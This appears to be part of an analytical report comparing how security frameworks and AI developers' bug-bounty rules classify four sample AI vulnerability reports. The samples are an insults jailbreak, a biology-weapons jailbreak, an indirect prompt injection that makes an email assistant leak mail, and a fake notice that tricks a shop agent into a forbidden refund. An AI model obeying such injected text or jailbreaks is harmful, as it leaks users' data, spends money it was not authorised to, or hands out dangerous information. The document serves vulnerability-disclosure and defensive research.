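| Microsoft | Content issue with no severity (stated) | Content issue with no severity (stated) | Critical (stated) | Critical or unrated, depending on who counts as a victim (inferred) |
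| OpenAI | Out of scope (stated) | Out of scope in public, paid in a private programme (stated) | In scope if it works half the time (stated) | Possibly in scope as a harmful action by an agent (inferred) |
| Anthropic | Out of scope (stated) | Out of scope in public, paid in a private programme (stated) | Probably in scope (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |

### Where the classifications differ

OWASP, NIST and MITRE each give the trivial insults report the same label as the biology report, which could help someone kill many people. OWASP's category is especially broad. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* lists harmful content, unauthorized access and influence over critical decisions among the possible results of prompt injection, and these cover all four reports.

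Google also treats the two jailbreaks alike, since in both cases only the finder sees the answers. Microsoft separates them by subject. Its "Inappropriate Language" category expressly includes insults, and another category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only information "not readily available publicly". If the biology prompt merely got the model to assemble published research into a usable plan, the report might not qualify for the weapons category. It could still fit the category for malicious uses, which covers content that greatly reduces the effort or expertise someone needs to do harm. Microsoft gives neither report a severity, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal biology jailbreaks and not for insults.

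The email report is classified most consistently across the schemes. Its status is least clear under Anthropic's rules, because the company's public bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code but excludes issues with a model's content and responses. The leak involves both, since the model obeyed text it should have ignored and the surrounding software let it send the email. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways around the permission prompts in Claude Code, so the finder would probably do better to emphasise the missing check on outgoing mail than the wording of the hidden text.

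The refund is the hardest report to classify. It is a direct prompt injection under OWASP's list, but it also fits excessive agency, because the shop let its agent pay out money without an independent check. NIST classifies its closest example, a user getting an agent to run database commands, as an integrity violation. But NIST counts a system prompt as a restriction on use, so the refund could also be misuse. In ATLAS, the fake notice resembles a prompt injection, and getting the agent to use a tool it would otherwise refuse to use resembles a jailbreak for privilege escalation.

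Microsoft's example of prompt injection closely matches the refund report. Text from an untrusted source contradicts the system prompt, and the model wrongly gives that text priority. The severity depends on whether the attacker can act "on behalf of another user". If the shop counts as another user, the flaw is Critical, because nobody at the shop has to click anything. Otherwise, it has no severity.

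The other developers' rules are no clearer. Google's bounty covers unauthorised use of server-side features, which might include a forbidden refund. OpenAI accepts reports of unlisted harmful actions by agents if the finder can show plausible and material harm, so a method for obtaining thousands of refunds would be more likely to qualify than a single refund. Anthropic forbids social engineering of any "employee, contractor, or representative", and it is unclear whether an AI support agent counts as a representative.

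Yet the refund may be the easiest of the four problems to fix. The shop's programmers can make the refund tool reject any order more than 30 days old, regardless of the model's output. The shop would probably be a separate company that buys access to a model, and the model's developer couldn't change the refund tool, so a report of the customer's trick should go to the shop first.

### How one changed fact alters the result

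The classifications differ mainly because the organisations look at different facts. OWASP and MITRE sort mostly by how an attack works, and NIST starts with what the attacker wants. Google and Microsoft look for harm to someone other than the attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic also consider whether the team that receives the report can fix the problem.

If the hidden text in the email report had told the assistant to delete the victim's mail instead of leaking it, OWASP and MITRE would still call it prompt injection, because the method would be the same. NIST would move the report from privacy to integrity, because the attacker would want to damage the mailbox rather than read it. Google would move it from leaking data to changing a victim's account, which has a higher top reward in flagship products.

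Now suppose the finder planted the hidden text and leaked only their own email, with no way to reach anyone else's. The method is still indirect injection, but Google and Microsoft would have no reason to pay, since the finder is the only person affected.

Whether the problem can be fixed matters most in the biology report. If the prompt worked because a programming error switched off a filter, OpenAI could fix the error in a definite step, which would meet one of the two conditions for an exception to its usual exclusions. The report might still fail the other condition, which concerns harm to users. An exception would be even less likely if the prompt worked because of a general weakness in the model's training.

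In their private programmes, OpenAI and Anthropic give more weight to the danger of the answers and a fixed set of questions than to how easily a jailbreak can be fixed. They pay for biology jailbreaks that may take a long time to address, but not for the insults, even though a simple filter might block them.

### Compatible rules and real contradictions

Most of the classifications in the table are compatible because the organisations are answering different questions. OWASP lists risks that application builders should defend against, whereas Google decides which reports it will pay for. Google could therefore agree that the biology report describes a serious attack and still refuse to pay for it. Similarly, NIST can classify a jailbreak as misuse while Microsoft investigates it as a content issue.

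OWASP and NIST disagree about what counts as prompt injection. OWASP includes all jailbreaks, but NIST's 2025 definition leaves out those that only defeat the model's training, such as the insults and biology prompts. A company counting prompt injections among the four reports would find four under OWASP's definition but only two, the email leak and the refund, under NIST's. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it means the two counts can't be compared.

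Google and Microsoft also disagree about leaked system prompts. If a user extracts a prompt that contains a password, the leak is in scope under Google (2023). Microsoft not only refuses to pay for such a report but also doesn't consider the leak a vulnerability.

OpenAI's safety bounty contains a smaller inconsistency. OpenAI puts all jailbreaks out of scope in one passage, but in another it excludes only bypasses of its content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact". The biology report clearly has a safety impact, so the narrower exclusion wouldn't apply to it. OpenAI probably intends the broader exclusion, because it directs people interested in biological risks to its private programmes.

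The disagreement over whether bounties suit jailbreaks is more a matter of judgment. Google says its reward programme is the wrong format for content issues, while OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some of them. All three could be right if bounties work for a few dangerous jailbreaks that companies can test against fixed questions, but not for every forbidden answer.

### How common exclusion is among AI companies

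The large developers' rules are not typical of the industry. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products have substantial AI capabilities. Ninety-six (36%) had no channel for reporting any kind of security flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

The University of Edinburgh researchers chose the companies from nine categories of AI products listed by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for policies on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, which websites use to publish security contacts. They found 168 policy documents and divided them into as many as 15 standard elements, such as scope and safe harbour.

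Forty-eight companies explicitly mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues broke the relevant passages into 422 units, each expressing one idea, and wrote a list of themes for coding them. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 units. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One researcher then coded the rest. The team also used archived policies and changelogs to trace 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025.

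The policies mentioned jailbreaks 11 times, and only three of those mentions put them in scope. Prompt injection did much better:

| Type of report | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Companies were most willing to accept reports that described a traditional security failure. The email report would therefore have a good chance of being accepted if the finder called it unauthorised access to data, and perhaps a slightly worse chance if they called it prompt injection.

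The 27% figure for jailbreaks is based on only 11 mentions, so one more acceptance in place of an exclusion would have raised it to 36%. The eight exclusions are equivalent to only about 3% of the 264 companies, so explicit refusals to accept jailbreaks are rare. A finder is much more likely to encounter a company with no reporting channel or a policy that doesn't mention AI.

A company may fix AI vulnerabilities even if its policy doesn't mention them. Piao and colleagues put 115 companies in a "silent" group, including Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Such examples are less reassuring to someone reporting a jailbreak that only produces text, because running unauthorised code is a traditional security failure.

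Seven companies explicitly refused AI reports. Tripadvisor, for example, excluded all attacks on its AI systems, while the bank Nubank excluded applications built on language models but said this was temporary. Another eight, including Dropbox and GitHub, let people submit AI reports outside their main programmes, without payment.

Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding AI reports of any kind, seven said the behaviour was expected, five mentioned problems with reproducing it, and four considered the risk low. Only two companies in the sample said they couldn't patch the problem, although OpenAI's and Google's explanations emphasise the difficulty of repair.

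Policies that mentioned AI were also more likely to protect finders. About 67% of them included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. Companies with more developed policies were also more likely to mention AI, so the difference doesn't mean that mentioning AI caused companies to add legal protection. It also doesn't show that the protection covered jailbreaks that the policies excluded.

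Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents in a public database of AI harms. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for about 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such content. The database relies heavily on news reports and public submissions, so it probably overstates the share of harms that attract attention. The researchers recommended that companies at least track these problems, but did not argue that bug bounties should pay for them.

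The sample has other limits. Gartner's lists favour established products, and the researchers couldn't see the rules of private programmes. They also left out businesses that only install a chatbot on their websites, so the shop in the refund report would not have qualified. Their data end in August 2025, before Google opened its dedicated AI bounty and OpenAI launched its safety bounty.

### Other developers and the bounty platforms

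Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes. Piao and colleagues quote Meta as excluding AI problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". That would be a reasonable ground for rejecting a report of a prompt that produces insults once in 100 attempts, but not one of a biology prompt that works reliably.

Amazon's reasons are closer to Google's. In the policy that Piao and colleagues examined, Amazon said hallucinations might concern only "responsible AI usage" and have no clear effect on application security. By the same reasoning, Amazon would probably exclude the insults and perhaps the biology report, but this is an inference because the quoted rule doesn't mention jailbreaks.

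HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bounties for other companies, both added OWASP's list to the categories finders can choose when submitting a report. Bugcrowd modelled its AI categories on the list in December 2023, with help from Ads Dawson, a member of the OWASP project's core team. A finder on either platform would therefore most naturally file a jailbreak under prompt injection.

The category doesn't determine whether the company will accept the report. Piao and colleagues found 49 companies that used a platform with AI categories but didn't mention AI in their own policies. Someone reporting a jailbreak to one of these companies could choose a label without knowing whether anyone would investigate the report.

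### Cisco's combined taxonomy

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues at Cisco (2025) proposed one taxonomy for both attacks and harmful content. They argued that attackers often combine the two, for example by using a jailbreak to make a model write malware. They wanted companies to be able to record the attack and the resulting content together.

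The taxonomy has 19 objectives, which describe what attackers want, and 40 techniques for achieving them. Another 112 subtechniques describe variations. Jailbreaking is one objective, separate from "goal hijacking", which includes direct and indirect prompt injection. Harmful content is another, with 25 types ranging from profanity to weapons.

A company could describe the four sample reports with pairs of labels. The closest matches are:

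| Report | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | Jailbreak (AITech-2.1) | Harassment (AISubtech-15.1.8) |
| Biology | Jailbreak (AITech-2.1) | Weapons (AISubtech-15.1.18) |
| Email | Indirect prompt injection (AITech-1.2) | Data exfiltration through an agent's tools (AISubtech-8.2.3) |
| Refund | Direct prompt injection (AITech-1.1) | Tool exploitation (AITech-12.1) |

These pairs keep information that a single label would lose, so the company could count all jailbreaks or only those that produced weapons information. If a chatbot insulted someone without any attack, the company could use a content label alone, since Chang and colleagues say harmful output can occur without an attack.

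The taxonomy also helps with testing. Chang and colleagues recommend checking whether different jailbreak methods can produce each type of harmful content. They list five kinds of jailbreak, including disguised requests and attempts that use several agents, so testing each against all 25 content types would require 125 combinations. A company could then find that a safeguard blocks insults reliably but misses disguised biological questions.

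Two people could still label the same prompt differently because some of the taxonomy's boundaries are unclear. The taxonomy lists jailbreaking as both an objective and a technique, although people usually jailbreak a model to get something else, such as insults or weapons instructions. Chang and colleagues also say direct prompt injection can bypass safety constraints, so it overlaps with jailbreaking.

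The identifiers are inconsistent too. OB-002 means jailbreaking in the full list, but Chang and colleagues use it for data theft in a worked example. Companies exchanging incident records would need to agree to follow the full list, or one company could read another's jailbreak record as data theft.

Cisco's comparison with other frameworks also deserves some caution. Chang and colleagues rate their own framework as fully covering all seven areas they compare, and they give ATLAS no credit for content safety. ATLAS does mention harmful content in its jailbreak entry, though it doesn't classify that content by subject. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in promoting its own framework.

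Organisations that use the taxonomy must decide for themselves which content to forbid, how much risk to accept and what to test first. These decisions are especially difficult in cybersecurity, where Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the line between teaching about an attack and enabling one can be subtle. A security firm might want a model to explain an exploit that a general chatbot should refuse to discuss.

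Chang and colleagues don't rank jailbreaks by severity either. Profanity and weapons belong to the same broad group, "Safety Harms and Toxicity", so a company can't tell from the labels that it should respond faster to the biology report than to the insults. The first version also lacks a complete set of recommended controls for each objective.
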